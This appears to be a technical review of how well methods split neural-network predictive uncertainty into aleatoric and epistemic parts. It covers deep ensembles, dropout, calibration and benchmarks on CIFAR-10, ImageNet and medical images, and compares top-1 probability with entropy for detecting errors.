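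The length of training probably explains much of the disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues allowed at most 200 passes through the training set, however small it was. One percent of CIFAR-10 is about 500 images, which at their batch size meant two weight updates per pass. A network that has barely learned anything gives all classes similar probabilities, which raises expected entropy as if the image were ambiguous. De Jong and colleagues used more passes for smaller datasets to avoid this. They confirmed on a toy dataset that, with a fixed number of passes, networks underfit small training sets and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty.

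Longer training can also lead a network to memorise a few hundred images and become overconfident. Its aleatoric estimate would then start too low and rise as the training set grew. This would produce the rise that de Jong and colleagues observed, although they did not test this explanation.

The direction changed again when they took three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The aleatoric estimate fell as data increased, and its correlation with error was above 0.9. The epistemic estimate was very small throughout. Many practical systems start from pretrained networks, so results from networks trained from scratch may not apply to them.

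*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) helps explain the small epistemic estimates. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so they differ only through randomness in training. Jain and Bates separated this randomness from the effect of the particular data sample by retraining ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data. In their experiments, training randomness accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which is why ordinary ensembles do well. Copies of one pretrained network start with nearly the same weights, so they lack much of that randomness.

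Jain and Bates also derived that, with many training examples, mutual information should fall in inverse proportion to their number, so ten times as much data should cut it to a tenth. This is because it is then close to the sum of per-class contributions that Toure and Stephens use, and the variances in that sum shrink at the same rate. In Wimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensembles, going from 10% to 100% of the data only about halved mutual information. The Laplace approximation on MNIST came closer, with a sevenfold fall. The derivation assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data determine its parameters uniquely, which is doubtful for a network with 64 million weights.

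Calibration may bring the estimates closer to the prediction that more data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) presents a method that calibrates both parts of an ensemble's uncertainty together. With more data, the epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six datasets in one configuration and on five in another. The aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically. This is evidence that the drift in the aleatoric estimate comes partly from uncalibrated networks and is not an unavoidable result of splitting uncertainty.

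### Adding noise

Wimmer and colleagues added noise by shrinking the images. At 10% resolution, an MNIST digit has only 3 × 3 pixels. Total uncertainty rose under both methods, but they divided it differently between aleatoric and epistemic. The ensemble's total was 0.541, of which 98% was aleatoric. The Laplace approximation's total was 0.700, of which 55% was aleatoric.

Wimmer and colleagues consider the ensemble's low epistemic estimate implausible. They expected it to rise somewhat, because a network of fixed size has to learn a more complicated boundary between noisy classes. The low estimate agrees with the simple prediction, however, since more tiny digits would not restore the missing detail. De Jong and colleagues avoid corrupted images because an experimenter can't be sure whether a corruption makes the label more random or only makes the pattern harder to learn.

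A test with synthetic rectangles has the same difficulty. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell upright rectangles from flat ones, using clearly separated examples, and then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. They expected the added uncertainty to be mainly aleatoric. This was roughly true of the ensemble, but the Laplace approximation classed most of it as epistemic. That result is defensible, because the label of a nearly square rectangle is not random and the training set contained few or no such shapes. When they showed both classifiers irregular polygons, a class absent from training, both estimates rose for the ensemble, but almost only the epistemic estimate rose for the Laplace approximation.

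Changing labels at random is a cleaner way to add noise because the images stay the same. De Jong and colleagues shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels while also varying the dataset size. They compared the entropy split with a split based on Kendall and Gal's noisy logits, and measured how closely each estimate followed the classifier's error. The table gives the correlations for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10.

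| What changed | Estimate | Ideal correlation | Entropy split | Logit split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Amount of data | Aleatoric | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Label noise | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Label noise | Epistemic | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Under label noise, the logit split's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose together. A likely cause is the way it turns variances into entropies. It takes the average logits, adds random noise with either the aleatoric or the epistemic variance, applies the softmax, averages the resulting probabilities and computes their entropy. If the average logits for two classes are both 0, the epistemic estimate is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, even when the epistemic variance is zero because all the models agree.

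De Jong and colleagues average the four correlations' distances from their ideal values to get the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error. For the entropy split in the table, the distances are 0.04, 0.90, 0.07 and 0.31, and the average is 0.33. A method that makes no split and reports total uncertainty twice would score 0.5 if total uncertainty followed error perfectly in both tests, because all four correlations would be 1. Averaged over the four datasets, the entropy split scored between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers obtained the plausible models. The logit split scored between 0.51 and 0.73, which is worse than the 0.5 for making no split. The fine-tuned ensemble, which used the entropy split, scored 0.545.

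An ensemble of three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet gave a better result. Its epistemic estimate passed both tests, with errors of 0.026 and 0.015. Its aleatoric estimate followed label noise almost perfectly but also followed the amount of data, with an error of 0.947. Each correlation rests on only four training runs of the ensemble, because training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

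Correlations also ignore the size of a change. Kendall and Gal's aleatoric variance on Make3D hardly changed, yet its correlation with the network's error across the three training sizes is 0.48. An estimate that rose by only 1% in step with accuracy could get the worst possible score. To avoid this, Toure and Stephens measure the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate for each 1% rise in the aleatoric one, and treat values above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. When Wimmer and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 10% resolution, their ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose by 473% and its epistemic estimate by 67%, a ratio of 0.14, so by this standard the epistemic estimate was fairly free of contamination.

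### Larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found lower epistemic uncertainty in larger models, although a model with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways and should therefore have higher epistemic uncertainty. They trained ensembles and dropout networks of many sizes on training sets of many sizes. On MNIST, the epistemic estimate fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed for large networks trained on little data, where they had expected a peak. Accuracy did not collapse, and larger networks were generally more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same images.

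The collapse can make the epistemic estimate misleading. Large networks trained on little CIFAR-10 data gave lower epistemic estimates for photographs of house numbers, a kind of image they had never seen, than for ordinary test images. Using the estimate to detect the unfamiliar images was worse than guessing.

Their ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, a common design for image classification, behaved as expected only with about 1,000 training images or more. Below that, adding data increased the epistemic estimate. In Wimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble, the estimate also rose at first, from 0.232 at about 500 images to a peak of 0.332 at about 1,000, and then declined. This may be partly because barely trained networks all give every class a similar probability, so they agree with each other, and mutual information measures only disagreement.

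*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation for the effect of network size. Suppose four networks give "horse" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and give the remaining probability to "zebra". Their average for "horse" is 0.5 and their mutual information is 0.531 bits. If we instead pair each 0.9 network with a 0.1 network and treat each pair's average as a single model, both pairs output 0.5 and the mutual information is zero. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in either case, but the entropy split now counts all of it as aleatoric.

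Kirsch showed this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was worse at identifying pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. Disagreement within and between groups always adds up to the disagreement of all 24 networks, so averaging hides the disagreement inside the groups without removing it.

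He hypothesizes that a wide network works like such a group, because each layer averages over many units. Ensembles of wide networks would then be ensembles of ensembles. He trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, at widths from 1 to 128 times a small base size. The average gap in mutual information between digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing shrank from 0.188 to 0.100, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly, from 82.4% to 84.8%. A score can therefore still be useful for ranking images after its values shrink. The shrinkage matters when someone reads the score as an amount, for instance to decide whether collecting more data is worthwhile.

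Kirsch also looked for the hidden disagreement inside one wide network. He trained ten masks, each keeping a different part of the network's weights, and compared the resulting small networks. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained wide networks. Results were mixed for pretrained ImageNet classifiers, which he split by image region instead. Kirsch accepts that the experiments are consistent with his explanation but do not prove it.

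A model's size can also change its aleatoric estimate. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the capacity of random forests and small neural networks on a dataset with two numerical features, the aleatoric estimates fell considerably, even though the noise in the data was the same and accuracy was fairly stable. The epistemic estimates hardly changed. Across these studies, reasonable models gave different aleatoric estimates for the same dataset.

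### Tests with a known answer

Most of these experiments compare averages over a test set, so they give little information about individual images. Random label changes add noise to all kinds of training image, so a method could pass the label-noise test by estimating the overall noise level and reporting it for every image, even if it could not tell a blurred digit from a clear one. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on averages does not guarantee a correct split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each image. They considered using disagreement between human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty, but rejected it because people may disagree about an image that is difficult without being truly ambiguous.

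In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) made data for which the truth is known, so that estimates could be compared with it for each input. They kept the inputs from 13 real tables of measurements but replaced the values to be predicted with ones generated by random functions plus noise of known variance. Because they knew how they had drawn the functions, they could calculate which ones remained plausible given a training set. Combining the tables with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of missing data gave 312 tasks.

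They define true epistemic uncertainty as the prediction's expected extra loss over those plausible functions. With squared error, it has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible values + (average plausible value − prediction)²

For example, suppose the value at some input is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and a network predicts 13. The plausible values have an average of 10 and a variance of 4, so the epistemic uncertainty is 4 + (13 − 10)² = 13. If every network in an ensemble predicts 13, their disagreement is zero because they all make the same mistake.

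Wizgall and colleagues measured how well 17 methods ranked inputs by uncertainty. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible values better than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, so shared mistakes are a general weakness, found not only in ensembles. The two best methods used Gaussian processes, which base a prediction's uncertainty on how similar the input is to the training data.

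A common complaint is that a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together. Knowing the true values also makes it possible to check whether they should. In these tasks, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the plausible values had an average correlation of 0.42. The estimates had a correlation of 0.36 for deep ensembles and 0.50 for dropout networks, both close to the true figure. For one method based on decision trees the correlation was 1.00, so its two estimates were effectively the same. A correlation between the estimates is therefore proof of failure only if it is clearly higher than the correlation between the true quantities.

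All 312 tasks involve predicting a number from a table, so they do not test image classifiers, softmax probabilities or the entropy split. But they raise doubt about a popular test for image classifiers, which judges an epistemic estimate by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines and used its epistemic estimate to pick out red wines. When they included all the wines, the ranking of the methods closely matched their ranking against the known truth. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the rankings no longer agreed, and deep ensembles moved from sixth place to first.

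## Benchmarks of whether the two estimates measure different things

A method can respond correctly to more data or more noise on average and still split a particular image's uncertainty incorrectly between aleatoric and epistemic. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) looked for this problem image by image, comparing nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using thirteen measures of performance.

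To keep the comparison fair, they used one network design per dataset and trained every method with five random seeds. On ImageNet, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 more epochs. On CIFAR-10, they used a larger network, Wide ResNet 28-10. They compared only eighteen methods on ImageNet because one other was unstable there and needed too much memory.

Twelve of the methods give several plausible predictions for each image, so the entropy split applies to them. They include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and evidential methods, in which a single network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The other seven include the baseline, a plain network.

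### Estimates that rise and fall together

On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A rank correlation of 1 means both estimates put the images in the same order. At 0.99, a user looking for images with high epistemic uncertainty will get nearly the same list from the aleatoric estimate. Adding corrupted photographs, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, lowered the ImageNet correlations only slightly.

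Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the estimates are so similar because they come from the same logits. A small calculation supports this. Suppose two models classify two images as cat or dog, and their logits differ by the same amount on both images. The last two columns are in nats.

| Cat's logit minus dog's, in each model | Probability of cat | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
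| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.096 | 0.002 |

The epistemic estimate is about fourteen times as large for the first image, because the softmax compresses differences between logits when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If the models' logits differed by 1 on every image, the two estimates would rank all the images identically. We should therefore expect high correlations between the estimates unless the difference between the models' logits varies greatly across images.

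### Human disagreement as ground truth

Some of the correlation could also be real, since ambiguous images might be the ones that networks have learned least about. Checking this requires a true value for at least one kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues took the true aleatoric uncertainty to be the disagreement between people who labelled the same image. The labels came from ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelling of the ImageNet validation images, and CIFAR-10H, which covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

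The calculation treats the annotators' vote shares as class probabilities and takes their entropy. If 40 of 50 people label a picture as a cat and 10 label it as a dog, the true aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.50 nats. CIFAR-10H has at least 50 labels per image, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) reports a mean entropy of 0.17 for the dataset. In nats, that is the entropy of a 48-to-2 vote.

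One reason to doubt this standard is that people can disagree because some of them don't know the answer, which is epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) accepts that human labels measure only total uncertainty, but assumes that the epistemic part is small for everyday objects such as cars and airplanes. That assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10's ten classes but less so for ImageNet, which has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

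Small panels also give noisy estimates of ambiguity. If each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing cat for a picture and a 10% chance of choosing dog, five annotators will all agree 59% of the time, and the picture will then appear unambiguous. Fifty will all agree less than 1% of the time. Many datasets have panels closer to five. CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have about four to six judgments per image, and FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion, has three to ten according to *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026).

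Unanimous images cause a further problem because they all have an entropy of exactly zero. The order in which an estimate ranks them can't improve its rank correlation, so even a perfect estimate scores below 1. If a share t of the images is unanimous and the rest all have different entropies, the highest possible correlation is about √(1 − t³), which is 0.94 when half the images are unanimous and 0.70 when 80% are.

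Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge the ties and don't know how high a correlation is achievable. As a check, they measured how well each method separates images with unanimous labels from the rest, regardless of how much the annotators disagreed. The ranking of methods was almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 but different on ImageNet.

### How much correlation is unavoidable

ImageNet has fewer training images in the regions where images are ambiguous, so networks should also have more epistemic uncertainty there. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated each method's epistemic estimate with the entropy of the annotators' labels, which replaced the aleatoric estimate. They computed the epistemic estimate with a formula that averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities and measures how far each model diverges from that average. The correlation was at most 0.45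 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that correlations above 0.78 between the two estimates come from a fault in the formulas that split the uncertainty, not from the images.

The conclusion is probably right for the highest correlations, but 0.45 is not a strict upper limit. Ties and small panels lower any correlation with the annotators' entropy, but they do not affect the correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, which compare two estimates with each other. If a perfect aleatoric estimate could reach only 0.6 against these labels, for example, a measured correlation of 0.45 would correspond to roughly 0.75 without the noise. However, the epistemic estimate may contain aleatoric uncertainty, which would make 0.45 too high.

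### Each estimate on the other's task

Nearly all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the annotators' entropy on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues chose the best available score for each method, so these figures are not limited to the entropy split's aleatoric estimate. No method stood out, and the plain network did about as well as the more elaborate ones.

The benchmark then tested each part of the entropy split on the task meant for the other. The epistemic estimates were notably good at predicting annotator disagreement. The aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, the task meant to test epistemic uncertainty.

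The second finding is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Blur and noise destroy detail, so they can make a photograph more ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, and the added ambiguity should raise an aleatoric estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues trust the annotators' labels only up to the second of five corruption levels, because people would probably label more corrupted images differently.

Results on faces show a clearer, though still small, difference between the estimates. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), an ensemble classified the emotions in FER+. Its aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.657 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.586 for its epistemic estimate. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the aleatoric estimate is better at this task. But the epistemic estimate was almost as good at finding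 faces with high disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.861 compared with 0.897.

### Pairing two unrelated scores

A system could take its two estimates from different parts of the network if one set of logits can't supply both. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the plain network's softmax output with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score detected corrupted photographs best and did not correlate with annotator disagreement, as one would want from a purely epistemic estimate.

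However, they had tuned the Mahalanobis score on a mix of clean photographs and photographs corrupted at the same level as the test, and no other method had this help. At the next level of corruption, both kinds of ensemble in the benchmark overtook it, and at the two highest levels it did worse than the plain network. It was also poor at separating right predictions from wrong ones on ordinary images. Some of the mistakes there should come from the network having learned too little, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty should pick those up. The score may detect mild corruption more than it measures epistemic uncertainty.

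The plain network's output is not purely aleatoric either, since it detected the corrupted photographs with an AUROC of at least 0.675, as did every other method in the benchmark.

A low correlation between the two estimates is easy to achieve, since replacing one of them with random numbers would do it. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore also require each estimate to track the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure. The ideal correlation may not be zero, since the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties were correlated in Wizgall and colleagues' tasks.

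*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) also built its two estimates separately, for programs that track objects in video, and found a correlation of 0.048 between them. It argues that its epistemic estimate is valid because the estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest versions of the same detector. This is not strong support, since Fellaji and Pennerath treated a similar fall in larger networks as a defect.

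Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be strongly correlated even when they come from different methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different technique for each, and the rank correlation between the two estimates still reached 0.91 for one model.

### Fourteen ways to get one number

To rank images, a system that uses several models must combine their predictions into one number per image. Mucsányi and colleagues considered fourteen ways of doing this. Three use entropy and three use one minus top-1 probability. In each group, one method averages the models' probabilities before computing the score, another averages their log-probabilities first, and the third computes a score for each model and averages the scores. The table applies these six methods to two pairs of models, with entropy in nats.

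| Outputs of the two models | Score | Average probabilities first | Average log-probabilities first | Average the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | Entropy | 0.562 | 0.519 | 0.499 |
| | One minus top-1 | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| | One minus top-1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

In the second pair, the models are each fairly confident but predict different classes. Averaging their scores hides this disagreement, whether the score is entropy or top-1 probability. The order of averaging and scoring can therefore matter more than the choice of score. Most of the other eight measure disagreement between models, for example by mutual information or the variance of the logits.

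Mucsányi and colleagues found that neither entropy nor top-1 probability was consistently better. The effect of the choice of score depended on the method and the task. The disagreement measures were among the worst scores for finding a deep ensemble's errors. With HET-XL, which predicts noise on the network's internal features, all the scores, including the disagreement measures and predictive entropy, gave similar results. For detecting corrupted photographs with a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process, expected entropy clearly beat the disagreement measures. With dropout, the two performed about equally on mild corruption, but the disagreement measures did worse than expected entropy as the corruption became more severe.

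The benchmark paper recommends choosing the score by testing it on the intended task, because none of the usual intuitions reliably predicted which would work best. The benchmark accordingly uses the best score for each of the twelve methods, while most of the others had only one score. Some of the small leads over the plain network may come from having more scores to choose from.

Those leads were small for error detection. Most methods' AUROCs on ImageNet were within 0.014 of the plain network's. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but they classified fewer images correctly, and the advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. When a system could decline the images it was least certain about, accuracy averaged over all coverages (one minus AURC) was above 0.91 for every method except Mahalanobis. A user who only wants to find errors therefore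 gains little from most of these methods, whether or not they separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Many papers on uncertainty test their methods only on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether CIFAR-10 is enough by ranking all combinations of method and score on both datasets and correlating the rankings. The correlation was about 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen measures. The table shows six of the thirteen.

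| Measure | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.61 |
| Accuracy averaged over coverages | 0.53 |
| AUROC for finding errors | 0.52 |
| AUROC for detecting corrupted images | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.22 |
| Correlation with annotator disagreement | 0.08 |

The lowest figure may partly reflect differences in how the two sets of human labels were collected. Small differences can also change the rankings when most methods perform almost equally, as they did at finding errors. The networks differed too, since only the ImageNet one was pretrained. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that any particular method behaves differently on larger datasets, but a narrow lead on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence for using a method on ImageNet.

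The two estimates were strongly correlated on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Most methods were also good at finding errors on both datasets, although these results were less robust on CIFAR-10. As corruption increased on ImageNet, dropout's AUROC for finding errors hardly changed, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

Mucsányi and colleagues also trained models on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. From 10% to 100%, a deep ensemble's average epistemic estimate fell by 77% and its aleatoric estimate by 64%. Wimmer and colleagues also found a fall, whereas de Jong and colleagues found a rise.

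### Combining methods for medical images

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, asked whether using a dedicated method for each kind of uncertainty would separate them better. To model ambiguity, they used an ordinary softmax network and three networks that generate several possible segmentations of one image. They combined each of these four with five options for modelling the network's own uncertainty: a deep ensemble, dropout, two versions of a method that samples weights around those reached late in training, and no method. This left 19 combinations, because the softmax network alone gives only one prediction.

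They trained each combination five times on three datasets, which contained 15,096 CT images of lung nodules, 2,260 MRI images of tumours behind the nose, and 1,345 photographs of the retina. Four or five specialists had outlined the same structures in each dataset. According to the theory, the aleatoric estimate should best match disagreement between specialists, the epistemic estimate should best detect unfamiliar images, and total uncertainty should be best calibrated.

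For each task, they compared the performance of the estimate that theory favours, U₁, with that of another estimate, U₂:

Δ = (arctan(U₁/U₂) − π/4) / (π/4)

The sign is reversed for calibration error, where lower is better. Δ is zero if the two estimates perform equally and positive if the favoured one performs better. For example, AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 give a Δ of 0.085. Two estimates that rank all images identically have the same AUROC, so a positive Δ for detecting unfamiliar images shows that their rankings differ in a way that helps with this task. Δ doesn't measure how strongly the estimates are related, and Christensen and colleagues warn against reading much into its absolute value.

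The favoured estimate performed better for most combinations and tasks, an improvement on the ImageNet benchmark, but the separation was incomplete. For combinations without an ensemble, the choice of ambiguity model affected how well the epistemic estimate detected unfamiliar images, especially for the lung images. This choice should have had little effect if the two kinds of uncertainty were separate.

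Deep ensembles did best overall. The table gives the ordinary softmax network's ranks, from 1 (best) to 19, averaged over the three tasks.

| Added method | Lung: performance | Lung: Δ | Tumour: performance | Tumour: Δ | Retina: performance | Retina: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Dropout | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Sampling around late weights | 9.3 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

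The ensemble of ordinary networks had the best average rank for Δ on all three datasets, ahead of every combination with a dedicated ambiguity model. Christensen and colleagues suggest this is because separately trained networks vary more.

They also found that the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one in every combination with an epistemic method, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding the two did not help. Multiplication can't change how the epistemic estimate ranks images, so it adds no information about which images are unfamiliar. The small size of the epistemic estimate may not be the main obstacle to separating the two, since the ordinary networks had smaller epistemic estimates than the generative ones and still achieved the best ranks.

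### Calibrating the two parts

*JUCAL* also rescales an ensemble's uncertainty, but it changes the members' logits before the softmax, so the effect differs from image to image. If zₘ is the list of logits from member m and z̄ is the average over members, the new logits are

z̄/c₁ + (c₂/c₁)(zₘ − z̄)

The constant c₁ works like the temperature in temperature scaling, and a value above 1 makes every member less confident. The constant c₂ scales the members' disagreement around their average. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data.

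Suppose one member gives cat a logit of 2 and the other gives it 0, while both give dog 0. The table shows how doubling each constant changes the estimates, which are in nats.

| c₁ | c₂ | Members' probabilities of cat | Average | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.529 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 and 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.638 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 and 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.387 | 0.282 |

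Each constant raises one estimate and lowers the other. *JUCAL* reports the same side effects for five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and states that no calibration method can adjust one part without any effect on the other.

The last two rows also show why good calibration does not prove that the split is correct. Their averages are nearly equal, so their log loss on this image is nearly equal whether the label is cat or dog, but the epistemic estimate is ten times as large in the last row. One pair of constants can fit the held-out labels better than another only because the same pair applies to every image. Where the members agree, c₂ has no effect, so the fit to the labels depends on c₁ alone. Where they disagree, c₂ can then correct any remaining overconfidence.

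This can improve predictions considerably. In one test with ensembles of five language models, it cut the error rate averaged over all coverages from 10.9% to 7.6% on the SetFit text dataset, while temperature scaling of the averaged prediction left the rate at 10.9%. Neither method made a noticeable difference on film reviews. The gain on SetFit shows that the members' disagreement contains information that scaling by a single temperature can't exploit.

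It doesn't show that the two estimates are correct for individual inputs, and neither do the tests in *JUCAL* that add training data. Those tests compare averages, and only for calibrated ensembles, so they also don't show how much calibration contributed. And if all the ensemble members make the same mistake on an unfamiliar image, c₂ has no disagreement to enlarge.

Collecting several labels per image provides a more direct test. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog on a group of images. Either every image is ambiguous, or half are clear cats, half are clear dogs and the classifier can't tell them apart. With one label per image, both cases give half cat labels and half dog labels. With two independent labels per image, the labels conflict on half of the ambiguous images but on none of the clear ones.

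*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* used several human labels per image to calibrate a classifier on half of CIFAR-10H, then tested it on the other half. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly unusual ones that the network had learned poorly, and those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly ambiguous to people as well. This is better evidence than a low correlation or a low log loss that the two estimates measure different things, but the method needs several labels per image, and most datasets have only one.

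## Which score finds more errors on ordinary and shifted images

Flagging errors doesn't require identifying why a prediction is doubtful. Hendrycks and Gimpel made top-1 probability the standard baseline for this task in 2016 with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on each of three datasets and tested how well top-1 probability separated the classifier's errors from its correct predictions.

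| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC | Average top-1 probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Ranking predictions by top-1 probability separated right from wrong ones well, even though the probabilities were misleading if read as the chance of being right. Wrong predictions on MNIST had an average top-1 probability of 86%, but right predictions usually had a higher one.

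Even with an AUROC of 97%, many flagged predictions are right because errors are rare. Suppose a person checks the MNIST predictions from lowest to highest top-1 probability. Each time they find an error, they note what share of the predictions checked so far were wrong. These shares averaged 48%, compared with about 1.7% for checking in random order.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, but mention it only in a footnote. They found its results "highly correlated" with those of top-1 probability and gave no separate figures. With K classes, this divergence is log K − H, where H is the entropy, so ranking images by it is equivalent to ranking them by entropy.

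### A benchmark with shifted images

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested both scores on a much wider range of images, using six datasets: wildlife-camera photographs, ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes, microscope images of tissue, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On each dataset they trained convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and newer vision transformers that had been pretrained on ImageNet.

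Besides ordinary test images, Jaeger and colleagues used three kinds of shifted image. The first kind showed an unfamiliar variety of a known class, such as a breed of animal missing from the training set. The second consisted of CIFAR images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The third belonged to classes the network had never seen, so every prediction on them was wrong. In tests with this third kind, they mixed the new images with familiar ones and left out any familiar images that the network misclassified, so that only the new images counted as errors.

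The scores came from research fields that had rarely compared their methods. Jaeger and colleagues computed top-1 probability, predictive entropy and the highest logit, both from a single run and from 50 dropout runs. They also included expected entropy, mutual information, three methods that train a network to estimate its own confidence, and, for the transformers only, a distance between internal features.

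They preferred AURC to AUROC because some of these methods change the classifier, and a method that added easily detected errors could raise AUROC while making the system worse. For example, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the correct class, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 than top-1 probability averaged over dropout runs. But the dropout networks were more accurate and had the better AURC, 67.0 compared with 72.7. These figures, like all the AURCs below, are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

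None of the methods beat top-1 probability across the whole range of tests. Here is how it compared with entropy for the convolutional networks, using a single run per image:

| Training set | Test images | Top-1 probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | Ordinary | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet groups | Ordinary | 8.19 | 8.21 |
| Tissue | Ordinary | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 4.85 | 4.85 |
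| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | With unseen TinyImageNet classes | 198 | 196 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 289 | 308 |
| CIFAR-100 | With unseen TinyImageNet classes | 321 | 289 |

Entropy and top-1 probability tie on the tissue images because the classifier only decides whether the tissue contains a tumour, and with two classes the scores always rank images identically. The other differences were tiny except on CIFAR-100, where top-1 probability was better on ordinary and corrupted images and entropy was better on unseen TinyImageNet classes.

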